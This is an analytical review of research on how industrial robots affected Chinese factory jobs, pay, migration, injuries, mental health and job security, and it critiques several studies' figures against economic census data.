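The Chinese cities most exposed to robots are mostly in the east, the country's most developed region, and their workers lost jobs and hourly pay relative to workers elsewhere. But the two most exposed cities also had some of the fastest job growth, and many factory workers on the coast are migrants from inland provinces, which may bear some of their losses.

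### Where the robots are

The regional gap exists mainly because cities specialise in different industries. Many firms in Huizhou had robots, but none of the sampled firms in Qianjiang did. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to Huizhou's electronics industry and Qianjiang's garment and leather trades.

Early robot imports were concentrated in a minority of prefectures. In the customs data of Ma and colleagues, at least a quarter of prefectures had no robots by 2010, and the average number per person was more than eight times the number in the prefecture three-quarters of the way up the ranking. The top quarter must therefore have had nearly all the robots. Subsidies probably widened the gap. The six places Ma and colleagues identify as the heaviest subsidisers of robots are Shanghai, Nanjing and four in Guangdong, all in coastal provinces.

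Giuntella and Wang's comparison of cities, based on yearbook data, suggests that losses were larger where manufacturing provided a larger share of jobs. The table splits the cities at the median manufacturing share of jobs in 2000. It shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure by 2016, with standard errors in brackets. The wage and employment figures cover only the sector that the yearbooks treat as state-owned.

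| Outcome | More manufacturing | Less manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual wage | −8.0% (3.1) | +12.0% (9.3) |
| Employment relative to population (standard deviations) | −0.30 (0.17) | +0.11 (0.20) |
| Registered unemployment (standard deviations) | +0.66 (0.24) | −0.03 (0.99) |

The estimates for cities with less manufacturing are too imprecise, especially for unemployment, to show that those cities were unharmed. Shenzhen and Dongguan had the largest increases in both robot exposure and employment relative to population, although the yearbooks count population narrowly, which exaggerates the employment growth.

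When Giuntella and colleagues compared only cities in the same province, their results for individual workers were largely similar, though less precise. Differences between the coast and the interior therefore don't fully explain the losses either.

Recent evidence on regions is thinner. In *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026) used CFPS data from 2014 to 2022 and found that people in provinces more exposed to imported robots had higher incomes and higher-status occupations. They suggest that productivity gains and new tasks outweighed displacement there, but rich provinces may attract both robots and good jobs. Imports are also an increasingly poor measure of where robots are used, because Chinese brands now supply more than half of the home market.

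Some workers can do badly even when their province's average rises. OODA Loop's *AI and Robots Are Increasingly Fueling China's Export Boom*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from 2026, describes middle-aged day labourers in Guangzhou who wait for factory agents and sometimes earn nothing for months, even as exports surge. This account covers one group in one city, and robots are only one possible cause of their lack of work.

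### Did robots cushion the export slowdown?

China's exports fell from 26.0% of GDP in 2010 to 18.5% in 2016. Ma and colleagues examined whether prefectures that already had robots coped better. For each year, they related the change in the employed share of a prefecture's population to three things:

- the change in its manufacturing exports per person of working age
- the number of robots per person that its firms had imported by 2010
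- the two multiplied together, which shows whether the same fall in exports cost fewer jobs where there were more robots.

They used the number of robots in 2010 so that events during the slowdown could not affect it. They also compared only prefectures in the same province and year, so their results cannot show whether the coast did better than the interior.

Local events could still affect both exports and jobs, so the researchers built one shift-share instrument for exports and another for robots. The export instrument combines each prefecture's share of China's 2010 exports of 4,485 products with changes in other countries' trade in those products. The robot instrument combines each prefecture's share of the robots that each industry had imported with that industry's robots abroad. It predicts robots very well, but partly because it is built from the same 2010 locations that it is meant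 to predict. The results barely changed when the researchers used locations from 2005.

Falling exports reduced employment less in prefectures with more robots. Ma and colleagues report that, at the average export shock of $61.42 per worker, employment was about 0.16 percentage points higher in a prefecture at the 75th percentile for robots, relative to one at the 25th.

That figure appears to be about a thousand times too large. The researchers calculate it by entering the shock as 61.42, but their summary statistics report the shock in thousands of dollars. If 61.42 were correct, the same equation would imply that the average shock cut the employed share of the population by 84 percentage points, which is impossible.

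Robots also had a small effect when measured by the share of job losses they prevented, which does not depend on the units of the export shock. In a prefecture without robots, a fall in exports of $1,000 per person of working age lowered the employed share by 1.369 points. Robots reduced that loss by 1.484 points multiplied by the number of robots per person. At the 75th percentile of robots per person, which the study reports as 0.0017, they prevented only about 0.2% of the job losses from the slowdown. They prevented about 1.6% at the average of 0.0145 and about 8% at one standard deviation above the average. Robots may therefore have protected jobs noticeably in a few prefectures, but hardly at all in most.

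The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The effect remains when the researchers leave out the heavily subsidised cities or allow each prefecture its own trend, and they find no similar pattern from 2006 to 2010. But the estimate halves when they remove the 5% of observations with the largest falls in employment and the 5% with the largest rises.

The effect on wages from 2010 to 2016 was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers added the years to 2019, wages held up significantly better in prefectures with more robots. They report a gain of 0.311 log points, which would normally mean a 36% rise, but their wage variable appears to be multiplied by 100, which would make the gain about 0.3%. The error in the export shock would make the true effect even smaller. Ma and colleagues suggest that wages take years to adjust, but the added years also include the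 start of the US–China trade war, so they base their main results on the period to 2016.

### Selling at home instead

Tax records suggest that robots may have helped firms sell more within China. Among firms facing the same export shock, those in prefectures with more robots increased their domestic sales more, while their export sales did not clearly change. These firms also spent more on accommodation, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a sign of salespeople travelling to find customers in China. Jobs held up about as well outside manufacturing as in it, perhaps because busier factories bought more local services.

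The extra domestic sales may have helped the prefectures that made them more than the country as a whole, because some may have replaced sales by factories elsewhere in China. Ma and colleagues do not trace where the goods went.

Their result is consistent with the job losses in exposed cities because it measures only how robots changed the damage from falling exports. Suppose an export slump eliminates 20 jobs per 1,000 workers in a city without robots. In a similar city, robots replace 10 workers per 1,000, and the slump then eliminates another 16 jobs. The robots reduced the losses from the slump by 4 jobs per 1,000, but the city lost 26 in total, 6 more than the city without robots. Ma and colleagues estimate the 4, while Giuntella and colleagues estimate something closer to the 6.

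However, Ma and colleagues also found that employment grew faster in prefectures with more robots even when exports did not change. This may be because they use yearbook totals of jobs in each city, which can rise while many of the workers Giuntella and colleagues followed lose their jobs.

### Did workers move?

If robots reduce factory jobs on the coast, migrants may leave or stop coming, which would shift part of the loss inland. Giuntella and colleagues found no sign that workers had moved, whatever their age or education. Ma and colleagues found no clear effect on prefecture populations and suggest that the hukou system discourages people from moving.

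A survey that follows people over time can miss migrants who would have come to a city but did not. To check for this, Giuntella and Wang used migrants' share of the population in 31 provinces in 2010 and 2015. A one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure lowered that share by 0.13 standard deviations, and by 0.16 for women. This is consistent with fewer migrants arriving, but it rests on only two years of data. China's total migrant population also began to fall in 2014, so other changes in migration may have affected the result.

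*Are Robots Really Replacing Migrant Workers?* reaches a more favourable conclusion. Using a national survey of migrants from 2013 to 2018, it finds that robots raised migrants' employment rate. It attributes the rise to higher productivity and to robots splitting complicated jobs into simpler ones that migrants could do. It also finds that robots in one city did not draw migrants away from neighbouring areas. But the survey covers migrants only where they are living at the time, so it misses anyone who lost a job and went home. If those people leave the sample, the measured employment rate rises even if robots created no jobs.

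The government does not publish annual figures on how many migrants return to their home provinces. *Chinese migrant workers return home as urban jobs grow scarcer* (Langley, 2026) reports that analysts believe the number has grown faster recently. Jenny Chan, of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told Langley that older workers in particular are suffering from industrial upgrading, which requires new skills, and from the effect of US–China trade tensions on labour-intensive factories. Some go back to farming and take odd jobs.

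Returning migrants would also make the measured effect of robots too small. Giuntella and colleagues assign people the robot exposure of the city where they live at each interview. A welder who lost a job in Huizhou and returned to a farming prefecture would therefore be counted as having low exposure, and any time the welder then spent there without work would lower measured employment in the less exposed places.

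### Robots in other countries

Chinese regions that export a lot may also lose work to robots abroad, which make it cheaper for rich countries to produce goods themselves. *Global Production Automation and China's Export Adjustment* (2026) tests this with customs data on each city's exports by industry from 2010 to 2016. Robots in developed market economies reduced China's exports and made it harder for Chinese firms to enter new markets. These effects were larger in industries with low trade costs and many robots. Robots in countries that compete with China and have similar resources had no significant effect.

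The estimates by Ma and colleagues give a rough idea of how many jobs are lost when exports fall. In a prefecture of 8 million people, 6 million of them of working age, a $1 billion fall in exports is $167 per person of working age. That lowers the employed share of the population by about 0.23 percentage points, or roughly 18,000 jobs relative to other prefectures. This calculation does not show how much of any fall in exports was due to foreign robots.

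On Ma and colleagues' map of the slowdown, coastal cities kept relatively strong export growth, even though the coast sells most of China's exports and so would seem to have the most to lose. Growth in some central and inland cities was moderate or even negative. If foreign robots reduced demand for the coast's exports, other sources of demand made up for it.

Sharfaei and colleagues found that robots in Europe and the United States did not affect Chinese employment in any sector. However, they used national data for whole sectors, which could easily hide losses in a few exporting cities. Lin and Li found that European robots increased orders for Chinese parts but reduced orders for finished goods, and these effects could cancel out nationally while one city gains and another loses. Exports could also fall without a loss of jobs if firms found customers at home, as Ma and colleagues' results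 suggest some did.

Robots abroad may affect China more when buying from it becomes risky. Faber, Kilic and colleagues (2025), in *Global value chains in a world of uncertainty and automation*, found that uncertainty in developing countries led firms to bring production back to rich countries, but only where robots had made this economically feasible. The tariffs and trade disputes since 2018 could have this effect on China.

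China's own robots have the opposite effect. Zhan and Xing (2025) found in *Robot Imports and Firms' Export Adjustment* that Chinese firms that imported robots exported a wider variety of products and earned more from them. Zhang and Gan (2025) found in *Industrial Robot Adoption, Human Capital, and Global Value Chain Upgrading* that robots moved Chinese firms into more advanced positions in international supply chains. Ma and colleagues saw no clear rise in exports, but their comparison covered all the firms in a prefecture, including those without robots, which may have lost export orders to firms that had them.

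## How did robots change the jobs that remained?

A factory that installs robots still needs people to load parts, check finished work and repair the machines. In China those jobs became physically safer, and firms wanted more technicians to run the equipment. Many production jobs also became quicker to learn, which made the people doing them easier to replace. Most of the statistics stop by 2019, and nearly all the fieldwork took place in Guangdong province.

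### Which workers did firms want?

Dong, Pan and Chi (2022), in *How Do Industrial Robots Reshape China's Employment Structure?*, combined CFPS and IFR data and found that robots made people more likely to work as managers or technical professionals, relative to production jobs. Robots mainly reduced employment in occupations whose tasks overlapped with their own, whatever the workers' skill level, so a skilled welder would be more at risk than an unskilled cleaner.

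Studies of firms differ on which workers gained. Zhang, Gan and Fan (2023) found that firms with robots grew and that the effect favoured skilled workers. Li and Zhang (2024), in *How Does Robot Affect the Skill Structure of Enterprises?*, used a 2021 survey of Guangdong firms and their employees and found that firms with robots employed more people at every skill level, with the largest increase in the middle group. But Zhang and Gui (2026), in *The Impact of Industrial Robot Adoption on Labor Force Structure*, found that in listed companies middle-skilled workers lost most and new jobs went mainly to high- and low-skilled workers.

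Part of the conflict may come from how studies define middle-skilled workers. A welder with ten years' experience and a vocational graduate who maintains the welding robot could both fall in the middle group, even though robots hurt the first and help the second. Li and Zhang attribute the growth of their middle group mainly to changes in tasks, and found that its members were more likely to hold technical posts. The effect appeared mostly in high-tech firms, so it may not apply to a typical furniture or clothing factory.

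A job can also change while its title stays the same. Wei, Gu and Ji (2025) studied this with a national survey that asked people how long it takes to master the skills their job requires, on an eight-step scale from one day to more than three years. They split their sample of 2,832 people in industry between 2012 and 2018 into those with routine jobs, such as assembly, painting and loading, and those with non-routine jobs, such as research, finance and management.

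For each unit of robot exposure in a worker's city, the time needed to learn a job fell by about 6.5% for routine jobs and rose by about 18.4% for non-routine ones. A routine job that took 60 days to learn would take 56, and a non-routine job that took 180 days would take 213. Annual pay fell by about 2% in routine jobs and rose by about 15% in non-routine ones. Workers in routine jobs also felt less respected and saw worse chances of promotion, while workers in non-routine jobs reported the opposite.

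The survey interviewed mostly different people each time, so the results cannot show that any one worker's job became simpler. The rise for non-routine jobs is based on only 440 people. Still, a general slump does not easily explain the gap between the groups, because it would not normally make an engineer's job harder to learn.

### Retrained or replaced?

Existing workers seem to have made little of the adjustment to robots. Dong and colleagues found that robots shifted employment towards services partly because people entering the labour market took service jobs instead of factory jobs. They found no clear evidence that robots pushed existing factory workers into services. Giuntella and colleagues found that young people in cities exposed to robots took more training, while workers over 45 took no more than before.

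Huang similarly reports from fieldwork in Dongguan that only one of eight manufacturers studied invested in training its workers (*Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?*, Made in China Journal, 2018). That firm did high-precision metalwork, and its owner ran an apprenticeship scheme that taught people to change fixtures, adjust computer-controlled machines and eventually help design the production process. The other manufacturers had little reason to train workers, because so many left before their employers could benefit.

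Some labour agencies sold robot courses to individuals. One programme charged 6,000 yuan for a two-month full-time course and 15,800 yuan for a four-month advanced course. Most of its students were already electricians or machine-maintenance workers. One had quit an engineering job that paid 7,000 yuan a month after watching client firms install robots. An assembly worker earning 4,000 yuan a month would have had to spend a month and a half's wages on the basic course and go without pay while taking it.

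Workers with contracts longer than a year or a skills certificate did better in Wei, Gu and Ji's data. Robots reduced the need for quick thinking in other workers' routine jobs, but not in theirs. Certificates may have helped people get the more complex new tasks. Firms may also give long contracts to workers they already plan to train, in which case the contract reflects better prospects rather than causing them.

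Wei, Gu and Ji looked at 2,160 people who had left routine production work for jobs outside industry. About 79% had moved to sectors where jobs take less time to learn, on average, than routine factory work. A third of the 2,160 were in farming, 28% in trade and catering, and 15% in social services. The data don't link these moves to robots in particular, and people also leave factories to look after children or because they dislike the work.

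### Did the work become safer?

The strongest evidence that robots helped workers is on injuries. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Robots as Guardians*, compared cities by robot exposure and used three separate measures, because Chinese officials have reasons to under-report accidents:

- severe accidents and deaths in cities' official statistical bulletins
- injuries and work-related illness that people reported in the China Health and Nutrition Survey, a household survey
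- searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, for how to certify a workplace injury or claim compensation.

All three improved more in cities with more robots. In the official figures, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 0.25 fewer severe accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths per 1,000 residents. Between 2013 and 2019, the death rate fell from 0.0446 to 0.0218 per 1,000 people, and Luo and colleagues attribute over 70% of the decline to robots.

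That share is too large to take literally. If those rates held across China's 1.4 billion people, deaths fell by about 32,000 a year, and robots accounted for about 22,000 of that drop. China added about 629,000 robots in that period, so every 29 robots would have saved one life a year. If each robot replaced three workers, about one in 90 workers in those jobs must have been dying from the work every year, compared with one in 22,000 people in the whole population. Even at 15 workers per robot, the figure would be one in 430.

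More likely, cities that gained robots also became safer in other ways. A plant that buys robot arms may also install better ventilation and new presses with guards, and local governments may have inspected factories more strictly in the richer industrial cities. The three measures agree, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to misreporting, but they do not show how much of it came from robots.

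Luo and colleagues also asked how the injuries fell, which matters because a robot can prevent an injury simply by putting the welder out of work. Take a town of 100 people, in which 50 welders have a 4% chance of injury each year and 50 clerks have a 1% chance. The town's injury rate is 2.5%. It can fall in three ways:

| What changes | New injury rate |
|---|---|
| Welding becomes half as dangerous | 1.5% |
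| 20 welders become clerks | 1.9% |
| 20 welders lose their jobs and do not work | 1.7% |

In the Chinese data, almost all of the fall came from the first kind of change, and little came from moves to safer occupations or from job losses. Workers in physically demanding factory jobs benefited most, while senior professionals and service workers hardly benefited.

However, the household survey sorts everyone into 13 broad occupational groups, and one of them, "skilled worker", covers foremen, group leaders and craftsmen. A craftsman who stops welding and starts supervising a robot cell would stay in that group, so the data would show a safer occupation when the person had really changed jobs. The calculation also compares whoever holds the jobs at each date, so if a factory lets an injured welder go and hires someone else to load the robot, the occupation looks safer although the welder gained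 nothing.

### Physical relief and mental strain

*Pain or Anxiety?* (Liu, Luo and Seamans, 2023) examined workers' physical and mental health. The physical health data came from about 3,400 responses by manufacturing workers in the same household survey, collected in six rounds from 2000 to 2015. The table shows the change in the share of workers reporting a complaint in the past four weeks when their city's robot exposure rose by one standard deviation, with standard errors in brackets. The last column repeats the calculation with Japan's robots as the instrument.

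| Complaint | Workers reporting it | Change, simple comparison (points) | Change, using Japan's robots (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any illness or injury | 9.6% | −0.74 (0.24) | −1.78 (0.49) |
| Muscle pain | 2.4% | −0.37 (0.10) | +0.20 (0.25) |
| Rash | 0.5% | −0.16 (0.05) | −0.22 (0.13) |
| Cough | 6.8% | −1.01 (0.25) | −3.08 (0.76) |

The overall fall in illness or injury appears in both columns. A lifting robot should relieve muscle pain more directly than any other complaint, but the fall in muscle pain disappears in the second column. The result for rashes is based on about 14 people who reported one. Coughs fall by almost half in the second column, which is a large effect given that few of these workers can have used robots. Four of the six rounds took place before 2010, when China had very few robots.

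Liu and colleagues measured mental health with the CFPS from 2010 to 2016, which asks how often people had symptoms of depression in the past week. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. A one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure raised the score by about 0.045, from an average of 1.73. This is equivalent to one answer in 22 being one step worse. The estimate is borderline statistically significant.

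The effect was more than twice as large among workers aged 42 and over as among younger ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that older workers are more affected because they have less time to learn a new trade. They also interpret the strain as anxiety about losing work to robots, but the survey questions are about general mood and don't mention robots or job security.

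Liu and colleagues made other choices that probably make the strain look smaller than it was. They held hours of work constant, but Giuntella and colleagues found that robots lengthened hours. If long shifts help wear people down, the calculation leaves out that part of robots' effect. Controlling for hours also removed more than half of the sample. The study covered only people in manufacturing jobs, so it left out anyone whom a robot had put out of work.

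Liu and colleagues note that Gihleb and co-authors (2020) found a similar combination of fewer injuries but more mental health problems in the United States and Germany. The effect on mental health in China remains disputed, because the study that used CFPS data up to 2018 linked robots to better mental health.

### Skill and pay on the shop floor

Huang and Sharif made the closest study of Chinese factories during the robot boom. Over three months in Dongguan between September 2015 and January 2016, they visited eight manufacturers that used robots and four robot suppliers, and interviewed 51 people, including workers, managers, officials and labour activists. Their article *From 'Labour Dividend' to 'Robot Dividend'* (Huang and Sharif, 2017), the policy brief *Upgrading the Workshop of the World* (Sharif and Huang) and Huang's 2018 essay all draw on this fieldwork, so they count as one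 piece of evidence.

Researchers visited a helmet factory that still cut some ventilation holes by hand. New workers took six months to become good at this by hand and three days with a robot arm. Hand cutters made 15 pieces an hour and earned about 5,000 yuan a month, while robot operators made 40 pieces an hour and earned about 4,000 yuan, or 20% less. If both worked the same hours, the labour cost of each piece was 70% lower with the robot.

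Robots also set the pace of work. If an arm welds for 60 seconds at one bench while a worker clears and reloads another, the worker has 60 seconds each time, all day. On a manual line, a tired worker can slow down for a while and a neighbour can help them catch up. Wei, Gu and Ji found signs of this loss of control in their survey. Routine workers in cities with more robots had slightly less say over the content of their work, by about 0.03 on a three-point scale.

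Skill had been these workers' main source of bargaining power, and workers at a door factory in Dongguan lost it quickly once the owner began to automate. In 2011 the owner bought a semi-automatic machine that glued and pressed the layers of fireproof doors. Its operators earned piece rates, so their average pay rose from 6,000 to 8,000 yuan in the first month. The owner soon began hiring younger workers, and the veterans went on strike. After about two hours the owner offered to settle the wages of anyone who wanted to quit. Most of the strikers were in their 40s and doubted they could find other jobs, so they went back and were each fined 100 yuan. The owner then automated painting and cutting as well, and the skilled workers' pay fell.

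One striker's son, also a carpenter at the factory, blamed a lack of solidarity. Each unit had recruited from its own home province, and the units that would face automation later saw no reason to support the first.

Most of the production jobs that disappeared were lost as workers left and were not replaced. The helmet factory's moulding department shrank from 240 people to 120, and its manager said the firm had never had to ask anyone to leave. As many people left each year as worked there, so the firm only had to stop hiring. Employers can also speed up departures by withholding overtime. The local minimum wage was 1,510 yuan a month and the average factory worker earned 4,062, so losing all overtime could cut pay by up to 63%. Workers who quit for that reason have no claim to severance pay.

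Managers had a reason to exaggerate these figures. Half of the factories that Huang and Sharif studied received subsidies, and to qualify, a firm had to show that it had reduced its workforce and improved safety. In *Upgrading China through Automation*, a study of electronics manufacturers, local officials and low-skilled workers, Lei (2022) found that most manufacturers knew the limits of replacing people with robots but still overstated what the machines could do, to win money and prestige from local governments that had targets to meet.

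Low-skilled workers had little place in those policies. A summary of Lei's article by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the main parties as the state, firms and highly skilled "talent". When Huang and Sharif told a group of workers about the subsidies in Dongguan, some asked why the government paid employers and not the people those employers had laid off.

### Safer but less secure

Workers often welcomed the robots. Wu and Sun (2025), in *Little to Lose*, surveyed 2,445 production workers and more than 600 firms in 19 Guangdong cities, interviewed managers and workers at 76 companies and visited 34 factories. The table shows how workers who had experienced automation thought it had changed their jobs.

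| | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of injury | 54% | 7% |
| Physical effort | 63% | 5% |
| Working environment | 45% | 4% |
| Interest of the work | 35% | 9% |
| Pay | 28% | 7% |

Some working conditions improved because certain equipment works only in cool, dust-free rooms, which workers appreciated in the southern summer. Most interviewees found their work neither more nor less interesting than before. A semiconductor worker who used to do every step by hand told the researchers, "I now press the same buttons over and over again", but added that the work was easier.

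A government bureau distributed the questionnaires, so some workers may have given guarded answers. Wu and Sun argue that the bureau had more reason to emphasize the harm than to hide it. The larger limitation is that they surveyed only people who still had factory jobs.

About 47% of the workers thought a machine could take over their job within five to ten years. People with a local hukou worried more about this than migrants, even though migrants are less likely to have a formal contract. Wu and Sun argue that migrants had less to lose, because their jobs came with few benefits, so another would do as well, and many could go back to family land. Local workers also cost more to employ. In Shenzhen, a firm had to pay 6% of a local employee's salary for medical insurance, but as little as 0.4% for a migrant. The difference in worry was modest, about the same as the effect of one more stage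 of education.

Workers' statements that they aren't worried about robots are therefore poor evidence that their jobs are secure. A migrant may be unworried because the job was never secure.

Two studies suggest that jobs became less secure where robots spread. Tang, Xiao and Luo (2024), in *Do robots sharpen labour lawsuits in developing countries?*, found more labour lawsuits in Chinese cities with more robots between 2007 and 2019. They attribute the increase to firms that dismissed workers or cut wages and insurance to save money. Giuntella and Wang linked robots to strikes. A factory slump would also produce such lawsuits and strikes.

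Zhu, Li and Fu used the CFPS to track moves between formal and informal work from 2012 to 2018. Robots pushed people from formal jobs into informal ones but had no effect on moves from informal to formal jobs. The typical move was from formal work in industry to informal work in services, and it was most common among low-skilled workers and in smaller cities. Dong and colleagues, who also used the CFPS, found no clear flow from factories to services. Both results could hold if the total number of people moving barely changed but more of them ended up in informal jobs.

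## Did the feared mass job losses happen?

Robots did not cause mass unemployment in China. Manufacturing firms lost about 20 million jobs between 2013 and 2018, but mainly in industries that bought few robots. Manufacturing employment then held steady for five years while the number of robots more than doubled. The fears were partly justified, because workers in the cities most exposed to robots did worse than workers elsewhere.

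### What "77% of jobs" measured

*Technology at Work v2.0* (Frey, Osborne and colleagues, 2016), a report by the bank Citi and the Oxford Martin School, estimated that 77% of Chinese jobs were at risk of automation, compared with 47% in the United States. The 77% figure came from World Bank data. Frey (2019) repeated it in *Technology at Work v4.0*, and Giuntella and colleagues cite it among their reasons for studying China. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* estimated that machines could technically take over two-thirds of all jobs in developing countries, or about 1.8 billion.

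The 47% for the United States came from a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, and the Chinese figure is its equivalent. They chose 70 clear-cut occupations and judged whether the most advanced computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks of each, given enough data. They classed data-entry clerks as automatable and clergy as not. An algorithm then learned which traits, such as a need for originality or for dealing with people, separated the two groups, and they used it to rate how automatable 702 American occupations were.

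This method doesn't estimate when jobs would be automated or how much that would cost. Frey and colleagues point out that a job "at risk" will not necessarily disappear, and that the United States still had more than 3 million cashiers after shops brought in self-service tills. The World Bank calculated a second set of figures that allows for slow adoption, and warned that low wages make automation less profitable in poor countries.

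Ethiopia had 85% of its jobs at risk of automation, more than China and far more than the United States. Poor countries score high because many people there still do work that machines already do in rich ones. But firms in those countries have little reason to buy the machines, because labour is cheap.

The 77% figure also covers the whole economy. In 2016 manufacturing employed 103 million of the 776 million people in China's labour force, or 13%. Even if robots had taken every factory job, the other 64 percentage points would have had to come from farmers, drivers, shop assistants, clerks and others whose work industrial robots can do little of.

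### Foxconn and Zhejiang

Other alarming figures were for jobs supposedly already lost. In the best-known case, Giuntella and colleagues write that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016.

The 400,000 figure may come from the fall in Foxconn's total workforce. Chan, a sociologist at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, reports that it shrank from 1.3 million in 2012 to 873,467 at the end of 2016, a drop of about 427,000. If that is the source, the 400,000 includes everyone who left and whose job Foxconn did not refill, whether because of a robot, a lost order or work that moved elsewhere.

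Fortune (2016) reports that Foxconn had about 40,000 robots by 2016, so each would have had to replace more than ten people. The company planned to start with robots that helped workers at their stations, then fully automate production lines, and finally run factories with only a handful of people. It had individual automated lines in Chengdu, Chongqing and Zhengzhou. But according to Huang's essay in the Made in China Journal, the robots at its Kunshan plant broke down too often for Foxconn to use them widely on the assembly line.

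The claim about Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai, is harder to believe. Giuntella and colleagues write that the province replaced two million workers with robots between 2013 and 2015, and Chan gives the same number as jobs lost. Suppliers sold about 162,000 industrial robots in all of China in those years. Even if every one had gone to Zhejiang, each would have had to replace about 12 people. The two million must include workers replaced by other machinery, and it may count work that firms no longer needed people to do rather than people who lost their jobs.

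Some announcements were only plans. In 2016 MIT Technology Review described a Shanghai electronics maker, Cambridge Industries Group, that wanted to replace two-thirds of its 3,000 workers within the year. A robot arm on its packaging line was idle. Firms also had reason to exaggerate, since local governments rewarded them for cutting staff.

### Why officials were not worried

Chinese officials mostly welcomed the robots. Cheng and colleagues found 346 articles on industrial robots in *People's Daily* between January 2009 and January 2019. The articles mentioned an industrial, technological or robot revolution 206 times and job replacement or unemployment 85 times, and even those that discussed job losses were generally positive.

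Cheng and colleagues trace this attitude partly to history. Many Chinese people blame the country's inferior technology for the foreign invasions that began with the Opium War in the 1840s, and in a 2016 plan the State Council attributed China's past weakness to missing earlier industrial revolutions. The government also saw robots as an answer to a shortage of workers, so it had less reason to treat them as a threat.

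Dongguan officials reported that their programme had cut 71,000 jobs, but also that more than 75% of the 1,262 participating firms had kept or increased their staff. If the 71,000 were net losses, the remaining firms would have lost an average of more than 220 jobs each. The median manufacturer in the CEES employed fewer people than that, so the 71,000 figure more likely counts posts that machines took over, whether or not the workers left the firm.

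The firms invested about 140,000 yuan for each job cut, roughly three years' pay for an average factory worker in the city, so the programme looks like a sensible investment for employers. Chan puts the number of workers replaced at 87,000 for 2014 to 2016.

*People's Daily* added that other companies had immediately hired the few people who left. It gave no evidence for this claim, which later research contradicts more directly than any other part of the official case.

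Cheng and colleagues also found no sign in their interviews that employers or workers were nervous about robots replacing people. At the time, fewer than one firm in ten had a robot, and almost a third of the workforce quit each year, mostly for something better. Workers who expect to leave soon have little reason to worry about being replaced. The survey also reached only people who still had factory jobs. In Wu and Sun's later survey, almost half of production workers thought a machine could take over their job.

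### What the censuses counted

China counts the employees of all its firms in an economic census every five years. Manufacturing firms had about 125.1 million employees at the end of 2013, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on Major Data of the Third National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2014). The bureau's *Communiqué on the Fourth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2019) gives 104.7 million for 2018, and its *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024) gives 104.8 million for 2023. The small household businesses that the bureau classes as self-employed had another 16.4 million manufacturing workers in 2018 and 18.4 million in 2023.

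The timing of the job losses does not fit the claim that robots caused them. Firms lost 20.4 million manufacturing jobs between 2013 and 2018, while the number of robots in use rose by less than 650,000. Each added robot would have had to displace more than 30 people to account for the whole loss. Employment did not fall between 2018 and 2023, when the number of robots rose by roughly a million.

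The industries that lost the jobs do not fit it either. The next table combines 2013 census data with the detailed 2023 results from the bureau's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024). The first three rows are the industries that buy most of the robots.

| Industry | Employees, 2013 | Employees, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics and electrical equipment | 18.7 million | 18.6 million | −1% |
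| Cars | 5.3 million | 5.6 million | +5% |
| Metal products and machinery | 20.3 million | 21.8 million | +7% |
| Textiles, clothing, leather and footwear | 18.6 million | 10.8 million | −42% |
| Smelting of steel and other metals | 7.2 million | 3.8 million | −47% |
| Chemicals | 6.6 million | 4.4 million | −33% |
| Cement, glass, ceramics and similar products | 9.9 million | 7.1 million | −28% |
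| All manufacturing | 125.1 million | 104.8 million | −16% |

The three robot-heavy groups gained a total of 1.6 million jobs, while the rest of manufacturing lost 21.9 million, or 27%. The IFR's metal category may include smelting. Counting smelting as robot-heavy would turn the gain into a loss of about 3%, compared with a loss of about 25% in the remaining industries.

These census figures do not show that robots were harmless, because they do not measure how many jobs firms would have created without them. Industries buy robots partly because they are growing, and growing industries usually hire. The assets of China's electronics firms were 3.6 times as large in 2023 as in 2013, before adjusting for inflation, while their workforce grew by 2%. Carmakers' assets more than doubled and their workforce grew by 5%. Without robots and other new machinery, these industries might have added millions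 of jobs.

### Other reasons factories lost workers

Textiles, clothing and footwear lost 7.7 million jobs, more than a third of the total decline, although these industries bought only about 2% of China's new robots in 2024. This kind of work moves most easily to lower-wage countries such as Vietnam. The export slowdown also reduced factory employment. Some sewing may have moved into household workshops, which the figures for firms leave out.

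Services attracted workers away from factories. Between 2013 and 2023, service organisations added about 101 million employees, five times as many as manufacturing firms lost. Ageing and graduates' reluctance to do factory work also left factories with fewer people to recruit. Some of the movement was only a change in how jobs were classified. A China Daily report, *Spike in tertiary sector workforce boosting GDP* (Cheng, 2024), quotes Wang Guanhua of the National Bureau of Statistics as saying that some roles, such as design and quality inspection, had moved out of manufacturing.

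Wang also cited efficiency gains from smart equipment in factories in explaining why employment in industry and construction together had fallen by 8.3 million since 2018. But construction lost 6.9 million jobs and mining 1.3 million, which accounts for nearly the whole decline. Wang's point better fits the growth in manufacturers' revenue, which rose by 26% over the same five years, not adjusted for inflation, with almost exactly the same number of employees.

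Real manufacturing wages rose by an average of 9.7% a year from 2005 to 2016, which is further evidence against mass displacement, at least up to 2016. If robots had put huge numbers of factory workers out of work, employers could have filled their vacancies without raising pay much. The average is for "urban units", which may leave out many workers in private firms, where pay is often lower.

The official urban unemployment rate also stayed low, at around 5% from 2018 to 2024. This is limited evidence against mass job losses, because the rate misses migrants who lose a job and go back to a village, and it counts people as employed when they have swapped a factory contract for occasional delivery work.

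### How many people's work do the robots do?

Multiplying the number of robots by the number of workers each one replaces gives a rough upper limit on displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed three workers per robot in their model of the United States. Freeman and colleagues estimated about 15 for Chinese firms in the years when robots were scarce, which is probably too high for today.

| | 2016 | 2024 |
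|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 340,000 | 2,027,000 |
| Workers replaced, at 3 per robot | 1.0 million | 6.1 million |
| Workers replaced, at 15 per robot | 5.1 million | 30.4 million |
| People working in manufacturing | 103 million | 122 million |
| Replaced workers as a share of these | 1% to 5% | 5% to 25% |
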